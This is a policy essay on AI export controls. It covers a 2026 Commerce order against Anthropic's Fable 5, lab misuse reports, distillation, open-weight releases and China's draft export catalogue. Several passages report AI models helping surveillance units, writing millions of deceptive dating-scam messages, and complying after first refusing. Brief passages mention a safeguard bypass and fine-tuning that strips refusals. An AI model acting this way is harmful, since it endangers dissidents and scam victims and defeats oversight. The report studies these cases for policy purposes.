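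When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive only text. The weights stay on the server, and the user never sees the model's design or source code either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as releasing the model. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology. A brief look at an item doesn't necessarily meet that test, and potential access doesn't meet it. If a reply is not a release, Commerce had no authority to stop foreigners inside the United States from using the models.

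Commerce could answer that access does leak some of the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this. In response, the Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. Giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

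The comparison works well for an ordinary user who asks a few hundred questions. It is less convincing for a rival lab that sends millions of prompts to copy the model, because that lab is extracting something valuable. But this kind of copying, called distillation, would not justify barring a Canadian law firm, because the sensible response would be to bar the labs suspected of it or limit how much anyone can ask.

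Parts of the order had a firmer basis. If weights count as controlled technology, foreign employees who work directly with them probably receive that technology. A copy of the weights that a cloud company keeps on servers abroad would also have left the country in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein warns that keeping foreign staff away from the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

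### What BIS had said about cloud software

BIS had already answered similar questions in three letters to companies, known as advisory opinions. In the earliest, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the customer. Providers did not have to ask customers their nationality. The main exception was for a provider who knew the service would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

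Under a 2011 opinion, cloud companies did not need deemed export licences for foreign administrators who maintained their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The exemption covered only customers' content on the servers. A company might still need a licence if the administrators saw other controlled software or technology, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's summary.

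BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then considered programs that people use online without downloading them. It decided that this use involved no export of software, even when the users worked for a foreign government and the program contained encryption that BIS would otherwise have restricted. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

These opinions favour Anthropic, and companies have relied on them for years. BIS still had all three on its website at the end of June. But the opinions don't fit AI perfectly. The 2009 one was about a provider whose customers supplied their own data and ran programs it could not see. An AI lab runs its own model, which may give customers information they never had. This difference and the 2014 caveat leave room to argue that some of a model's answers are exports of technology, but very little room to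 argue that all of them are.

### From foreign spies to all foreigners

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter used it to restrict foreigners from every country, on the theory that someone in a friendly country might pass access on to a hostile one.

That concern is reasonable, and BIS has a similar one about chips sent through Malaysia. But its chip rule singles out five countries, while the June order applied equally to a hospital in Denmark and a ministry in Moscow. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says it is unprecedented to ban access worldwide on this ground.

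The ban was also poorly matched to the danger, because a method of getting past a model's safeguards works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. Read literally, the order barred British security researchers from using Fable 5 but let American criminals use it.

The power to impose interim controls on emerging technology would support a worldwide rule better, because it isn't tied to particular countries, but it wouldn't settle whether a model's reply is an export. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia. However, according to the Harvard essay, the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and it is doubtful that Commerce can adopt the Treasury's broader approach.

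### Could the government control individual answers instead?

Rozenshtein separates three things that an export control on AI might cover. They would affect very different groups of people.

| What the government controls | Who is affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone who receives a copy abroad | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Certain answers | Foreigners who obtain controlled technical information | Recognising those answers in real time |
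| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The case for restricting ordinary users is strongest for controls on certain answers. If an engineer needed a licence to email a controlled radar design to someone in Russia, it is hard to see why no licence should be needed for a model to write out the same design for that person. A reply clearly releases its own contents, so for these controls it doesn't matter whether it also releases the model.

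The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers would produce export-controlled information. It described the results in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The testers asked plain questions about several categories of military equipment on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled weapons and related items, without trying to get past any safeguards. An expert on the rules assessed the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category.

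The tests show that models can give such answers, but not how often. Nobody built a way to check whether the information was correct. The institute kept the categories secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The tests also concerned the State Department's arms export rules, not the Commerce rules that Lutnick used, although the two define controlled information in similar ways.

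If answers can be exports, the institute argues, the exporter is the developer, who decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. BIS can impose civil penalties for an unauthorised export without proving fault, so a developer might have to pay even if a user had bypassed the safeguards. In its defence, the developer would probably cite the 2009 opinion, in which BIS said that a cloud company does not export the results of its customers' computing, although those customers had supplied the data themselves.

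The controls are hard to apply to a model's answers. An expert may need hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled. The result also depends on the recipient. A Canadian in Canada may be allowed to receive something that a Russian in Russia may not, and users can lie about who and where they are. Published information is generally exempt, so someone would also have to check whether the information in each answer had been published. A developer that blocked everything doubtful would ruin its model for engineers and students.

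Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory, since it named the two models but no particular answers. But such a narrower control would have fit the government's stated concern much better. The dispute ended when Anthropic changed its filter so that requests blocked on Fable 5 go to an older model. Commerce might have achieved much the same result by letting the company keep operating on condition that it fixed the filter within a few days.

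### A lawsuit without a ruling

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that neither the Export Control Reform Act nor any other statute authorized the order. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great national importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs.

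Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Legion's own lawyers at Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on any of Legion's arguments. This could easily happen again, because an order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful. Such an order can still seriously harm a business, and Legion told the court that its viability was at risk.

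Anthropic was the obvious company to sue over the ban, but it chose to negotiate. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and talks probably offered a faster way to restore access to its models.

### How the power has worked since

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

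He also said that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary testing scheme in the president's June executive order. After what happened to Anthropic, labs may feel they have little choice but to comply.

On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had requested this restriction but had not publicly ordered it. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company did not think such reviews were sustainable.

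No second order of this kind against an AI model had become public by early December 2026. BIS sends these letters confidentially, so there may have been others, but an order that made a popular model unavailable would be hard to hide.

Congress could settle some of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives approved by 369 votes to 22 in January, five months before the order. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy. The bill still weakens Commerce's case for the June order, because members would hardly have needed to create a power that BIS already had. However, a vote by one chamber is not law, and a judge might not give it much weight.

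The House and Senate versions of the bill would affect AI models differently. The House text, published in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, covers any foreign person's access over the internet to an item under American export jurisdiction. It might support another order like the one in June, if a model counts as such an item. The Senate version, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only people and organisations connected with countries such as China. It would not cover a chatbot, which is finished software. On 25 June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the bill, in its appeal *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

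In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed rented chips in its own rule but did not use it to control AI models themselves.

### An emergency step or an arbitrary one?

Officials had some good reasons to act on 12 June. The warning came from a company that knew Anthropic's technology well and had a financial stake in its success. Without its safeguards, the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. By Sacks's account, the government asked for a voluntary fix first. If the gap in the safeguards had been as serious as officials feared, a delay of a few days could have mattered, and Congress had not given them a better tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model.

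But Amodei had also asked for independent testing and protection against political favouritism, and the order provided neither. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, a measure that a federal judge found unlawful in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves that Lutnick, who runs a different department, acted out of spite.

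The emergency defence is fairly convincing for the first few days and weaker after that. Officials had one reported bypass to check, and the obvious test was whether other public models could do the same things. Rasser thinks a properly equipped agency could run that test in 72 hours, then impose a temporary remedy and publish its reasons within 30 days. If other models could do the same, the government should either have restricted them too or let Fable 5 return. It kept Fable 5 offline for two and a half weeks and, as far as the public record shows, gave no reasons for treating it differently. The charge that the order was arbitrary is therefore much stronger as a criticism of the government's process than of its motives.

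### How well did the order govern use abroad?

This happened quickly because Anthropic has its headquarters in the United States and can withdraw a hosted model from every user at once. International law posed little obstacle, because a state may regulate its own companies. It was unclear, however, whether Congress had given the Commerce Department this power.

The order separated dangerous users from everyone else very poorly. Anthropic said the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, whom the order was not meant to affect. The second letter was more precise because it named the organisations that could have access. That works for a few dozen operators of power grids or banks, but nobody can draw up such a list for the general public. If labs checked every user's nationality, a future order could at least spare Americans, but all foreigners would still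 lose access, however harmless their work.

The government also did not need to know how people abroad were using Fable 5. It learned of a weakness in the model from a company that had tested it. Such a warning can work for flaws that anyone might exploit. It would not have revealed the police force in the earlier example, which used a model to pick out 200 protest organisers, because that model worked as intended.

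The order gave no one a remedy. People who lost access got no compensation, and an injured person abroad could not have asked BIS to use its power.

An "is informed" letter can be quite selective, though, when used in the ordinary way. BIS could tell an American lab that it needs a licence to serve one police force, and every other customer would keep access. BIS has already restricted exports to police in Xinjiang on human rights grounds. Such a letter would still depend on the disputed idea that answering a prompt is an export. Someone would also have to tell BIS about the arrests, and officials would have to care enough to act. Unless all of that happens, the lab decides whether to close the police force's account.

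## How much do the companies themselves police use abroad?

American labs have found real customers much like the invented police force in the earlier example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a user who was apparently a student at a Chinese police academy. The user got the model Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean a coercive interrogation or close monitoring of their movements. Claude had refused the user's first request but complied with a later one. Anthropic closed the accounts involved.

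No law required Anthropic to look for this user. The largest labs do much of this policing by choice, and a lab that hosts its own model can close one account without affecting any other. But the labs choose what to look for and how much to publish. They see much less of how a model is used once someone else runs it, and banning a customer doesn't undo what that customer has already built.

### What a lab can see and do

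A lab that hosts its own model has each customer's email address, payment details and IP address, and usually the text of their requests. It can also refuse to serve whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China and Russia, though users there still get in by hiding their location. When Anthropic sees signs of use from an excluded country, or of unauthorised resale, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. It checks only accounts it suspects, so a customer who looks ordinary may never have to prove their identity.

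Labs also screen requests automatically. Google uses classifiers and protections built into its Gemini model, and disables malicious accounts. Some users make screening easier by saying who they work for. One told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Screening works worst when each request looks harmless. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iran's security agencies. Claude had refused their explicit requests to profile people but had helped with much of their surveillance software, presumably because code that matches phone numbers to names looks like ordinary programming. In a fraud case, Claude posed as fake dating app users and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

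A stricter screen would catch more of this misuse but would also flag many innocent people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has 100 million accounts and security agencies use 1,000 of them to hunt dissidents. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one ordinary account in a thousand would produce 900 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take staff around 25,000 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

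### What the labs publish about misuse

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases of misuse. Four probably came from China, and others had links to Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran. More recent OpenAI reports cover fewer cases in more detail. In October 2026, the company said it had banned accounts behind a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America, and accounts whose Iranian users had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

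Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how hackers backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini in late 2025. Its entries on particular groups usually end by stating that Google disabled the "assets" involved, without giving a number.

Anthropic's report has the most on governments that watch their own citizens and exiles. One of the Iranian units claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, and used Claude to pick out 39 opposition accounts from about 155,000 tweets. A Chinese state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. China and Iran dominate the surveillance cases, but the labs do not look only at rivals of the United States. Anthropic also linked a propaganda operation to officials in the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, and banned an account it tied to an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance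 company.

Most of the leads came from the labs' own investigations or from other technology companies. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya, and WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian fraud ring described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic discovered the Israeli-Singaporean case early and closed the account while the customer was still testing its system. It found no evidence that the customer went on to use the system's later stages against real people.

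Readers cannot work out from these reports how much misuse the labs miss or how many innocent customers lose their accounts. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample. It shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it thinks this is appropriate, but its account of the police academy case does not mention any attempt to warn the ten people named.

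Each lab also chooses which harms to report on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted complaints about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI found that most of the posts attracted little or no attention. Secret foreign propaganda is a fair subject for a report, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in exposing people who campaigned against data centres and spread false claims about its product.

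### When somebody else runs the model

A lab sees much less of how its model is used when a cloud company resells it, as Amazon does through Bedrock, and almost nothing when a customer installs the model privately. In some business contracts, the lab also agrees not to keep prompts after the model answers them. These terms protect medical records and trade secrets, but they leave investigators very few prompts to review.

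Resale can hide the real customer even when every request reaches an AI company's own servers. Anthropic says the Chinese lab Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One of those customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked by street cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. The customer thought they were using Moonshot's model, and Anthropic did not know it was serving them until it investigated.

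The clearest failure was in Mali, where a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can generate a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that the ban did not stop the finished platform, which runs on the service's own premises with a different model.

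### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

A supplier's own privacy promises can also prevent it from checking what a customer is doing. Microsoft faced this problem in 2025 with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that used its Azure cloud service.

Journalists discovered the use. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was using Azure to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The archive was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, according to extracts published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, and said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of storage.

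The reviewers did not open the archive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the company does not look at customers' content in such investigations. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers instead read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including the unit's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

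Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Amnesty International noted that the company kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and still supplies the defence ministry with other products, some for security and military purposes. In a letter published in October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

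Microsoft's action was far more precise than the June 2026 order against Anthropic, since it affected one unit's services and left other Azure customers alone. But it was late, coming 50 days after the story appeared, while the unit seems to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. The people whose calls the unit had recorded got no remedy.

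Microsoft enforced its own contract, and it did not announce that the United States, Israel or the Netherlands had ordered it to. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote. A company with a weaker contract, or less fear of bad publicity, could have kept the customer.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Labs also turn away customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries it excludes. The main reasons, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), were that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to build rival models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that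 this was the first such restriction by an American AI company.

Anthropic kept its ownership-based ban after Washington suspended the ownership test for the Entity List, so a company can be stricter than its home government. But ownership is a crude guide to harm. The ban covers a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore, but it would not cover the police force in the earlier example unless Anthropic excluded that force's whole country.

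### How much did Chinese labs copy?

American labs have put a lot of work into detecting distillation, which means using a model's answers to copy it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. By September, its figures were much higher.

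| Chinese company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. That is about 640,000 a day, against 1.6 million a day in the later count. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising its accounts. Bans did not end the copying, because when Anthropic closed one large group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

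Other American companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google found one attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning that used over 100,000 prompts, and said such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the labs on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and said that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. They advised American labs to watch for abnormal use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

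ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond. The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims, according to the Chinese state media article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

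The ministry is right about distillation, which Anthropic agrees is often legitimate. But Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's argument does not address. The evidence still comes mostly from companies that compete with the accused, and the agencies' advisory has at least one odd date. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September. Large-scale copying very probably happened, though the exact totals are less certain.

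Anthropic's investigation of distillation also suggests how much a lab can learn about its users when its own business is at stake. Anthropic identified companies behind thousands of false names, and sometimes the staff responsible. A lab that put as much effort into finding police forces and their contractors would probably find more of them.

### What could a home state make compulsory?

The United States has tried to require identity checks before. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers for attacks. The department's draft rule, published three years later, would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

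The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement. The November 2026 rule on rented chips revived part of the idea, since large data centres abroad are expected to find out who owns their customers. But both measures concern rented computing power, so neither would make a lab check who is using its chatbot.

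Checking every user's identity would harm some of the people the checks were meant to help. A dissident might have to send a passport to an American company before asking a model for legal advice, and the US government could demand that record under the CLOUD Act. People without identity documents would lose access. The checks would also make it easier to cut off foreigners as a group. In June 2026, Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off other users too.

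A narrower rule could apply only to organisations and require them to declare whether they work for a police, military or intelligence agency. That would identify the police force in the earlier example if it signed up openly. The consultant in Mali could have lied, but a false declaration would give the lab a simple reason to close the account. A rule that applied only to heavy users would probably miss the police force.

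Incident reports would take less work, since the labs already investigate these cases. California could add surveillance by foreign security agencies to the incidents that developers must report. Each report would include the number of accounts, how the surveillance was discovered, and any attempt to warn victims. The reports should not automatically go to the country where the harm happened, since in Mali that would have meant reporting the intelligence service to its own government.

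A reporting duty on its own would favour labs that don't monitor how their models are used, because they would have nothing to report. Under English law, monitoring can be evidence of control over what a customer does. A legislature would therefore need to require some minimum monitoring, and perhaps protect labs from liability based on the monitoring alone.

Audits could check whether that monitoring happens. An auditor might test the classifiers and examine a sample of flagged accounts, including accounts the lab decided not to ban. This would let more people read some private conversations, but Microsoft's review found useful evidence in business records without opening any customer content. Reviewing such records could also work for a private installation, where the lab still has contracts, invoices and emails with the customer.

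Auditors and courts also need labs to keep evidence. Keeping every conversation for years would create an archive that hackers and governments would want, so a law could require labs to keep only the records of accounts they have banned or seriously suspect. In Mali, that would have preserved evidence of how the consultant built the platform. It would not have shut the platform down, because the intelligence service can now run it without an account at an American lab.

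## Can a country control models that anyone can download or that rivals can match?

Anthropic cannot switch off the surveillance platform in Mali, because the platform no longer runs on Claude. Customers can escape a lab's control this way because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and because labs in other countries offer models almost as good as the ones a government withholds.

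A lab's home country can try to stop it from publishing a model's weights, but once they are published, the country has almost no control over who uses them. It can also withhold an unpublished model, but Chinese labs have caught up with the best American models after about seven months on average. That delay could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, but it would make little difference to a police force that wants to rank protest organisers, because older models can already do that.

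### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A published model is a set of large files. With common compression, a model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about a terabyte, which a fast office connection can download in a little over two hours. Two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, together have enough memory to run it.

The developer cannot withdraw model files it has released or see what anyone does with them. It also loses most of its ability to correct mistakes. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after the June 2026 bypass, but a classifier is a separate program from the model, so people who download a model can run it without a classifier.

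A downloaded model still refuses the requests its lab trained it to refuse, but users can remove this behavior with further training. In 2023 the research group Palisade did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out information relevant to biological weapons. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but could still use it if someone supplied it along with a question. A home state could require such filtering before a model is published, which would benefit every country where people use the model. Filtering would not help in the case of the police force, because no developer can filter out the ability to sort a list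 of names.

### Why American export rules exclude published technology

American export rules don't apply to most published technology and software. Something counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. An American lab would usually need a licence to send unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List, assuming that weights count as technology, but it can post the same weights online for anyone to download, including that company.

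The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have kept the exclusion for published model weights. It would also have exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one, because withholding a model achieves little when a better one is free. A Chinese lab could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a model stronger than any already published.

The exclusion gives labs an incentive to publish their weights, since a careful lab that keeps them on its own servers may need licences, while one that gives up all control by publishing them needs none. To close this gap, a government would have to require labs to get permission before publishing, as the United States tried to do with encryption software in the 1990s.

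### How encryption software spread despite export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed an arms export licence to send it abroad. Officials readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore made one web browser for Americans and one with weaker encryption for foreigners. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit code in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

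Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP in 1991 and gave it away, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. The rules covered electronic copies but not printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped more than 6,000 pages of source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into a working program.

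Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he challenged the rules in court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment because the rules set no firm deadline for a decision and provided no review by a court.

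*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for the claim that code is speech, though it is often cited as settling the question. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing, and no final ruling on the constitutional question followed. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were valid.

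These rulings are harder to apply to model weights. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that people read source code, and declined to say that all software is expressive. People don't read a model's weights, which can number 2 trillion, to learn its author's ideas. A court might decide that weights are closer to a machine than to a paper, or it might protect their publication because researchers study and modify them. A law requiring a licence to publish weights would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge, and the result is hard to predict.

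The courts were one reason for the change of policy. Another was that American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, including 167 that used strong encryption. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

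The old controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, as the intelligence agencies wanted. They also left lasting security flaws. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites, including the NSA's, into using the weak keys designed for export.

The PGP precedent applies strongly to published weights, which are just as easy to copy. It applies less to models that labs keep private. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a description in a journal, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips and a lot of money. A country that controls a model before its weights are published therefore has more time before a rival model appears.

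### China's controls on exporting models

China matters most here because its labs publish the leading open-weight models. Its main means of control is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

The best-known use of the catalogue concerned TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Later that month China added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's recommendation algorithm in a sale. When a mostly non-Chinese joint venture took over the American business in January 2026, ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm instead of selling it. The catalogue gave Beijing leverage because buyers wanted a secret algorithm held by a single company whose headquarters and engineers were in China.

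According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials began discussing similar limits on AI models in June 2026, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI.

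The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if it met any one of three tests, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the draft, lists:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first test uses the same number as California's SB 53. The second is easy to avoid, since a lab could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so the third test would cover it if DeepSeek had not already published it. Whether a model meets the third test depends on which ranking officials use.

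Other entries in the draft would bar companies from exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI, or any model trained on "core data", the category most sensitive for China's national security. Companies would need a licence to export AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. General-purpose models can also find such flaws, so officials may have to decide whether these entries cover them.

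In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that China's commerce ministry decides whether something is an export by whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners who use a model through an app, a website or a software connection don't receive the technology, so the draft doesn't restrict that use. American officials held a similar position on cloud software before June 2026.

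| Route | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Use over the internet | The June 2026 order restricted it, on disputed legal grounds | Not an export |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | No general licence requirement for weights, but officials can impose one by letter | Licence needed for a restricted model |
| Public release of weights | Published weights are excluded | Licence needed for a restricted model, but almost automatic |

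Unlike the United States, China claims the power to control publication itself, though for now it plans to use that power lightly. The draft excludes technology that is already public. For new open releases, the ministry promises to grant a licence almost as soon as a company reports the release. It promises the same when a company installs its model on its own cloud servers abroad.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of the firm that owns it. They must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. The duty also covers transfers already under way on that date. An open release has no single recipient, so officials can learn from the register that a model is coming, but not who will download it.

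Companies have found the duty easy to meet so far. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to the state media account 玉渊谭天, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Chinese lab Z.ai's new model became downloadable in the same few days, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). 玉渊谭天's own article, *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), adds that officials had consulted leading companies since the first half of the year and adjusted the AI entries to reflect their concerns.

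The comment period ended on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December, so companies still have to register but do not yet need the new licences. Beijing could tighten the system later without new legislation by slowing the automatic licences or refusing some of them, but that would not recall models already on foreign computers.

The draft would do little about the police force in the earlier example. Its officers could download Chinese weights or use a Chinese model online without Chinese officials having to approve the force as a customer. A Chinese company would need a licence only if it installed a restricted, unpublished model on the force's own servers, and the published criteria concern China's security, not the rights of the people the police arrest.

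### Can users replace a model that a home state withholds?

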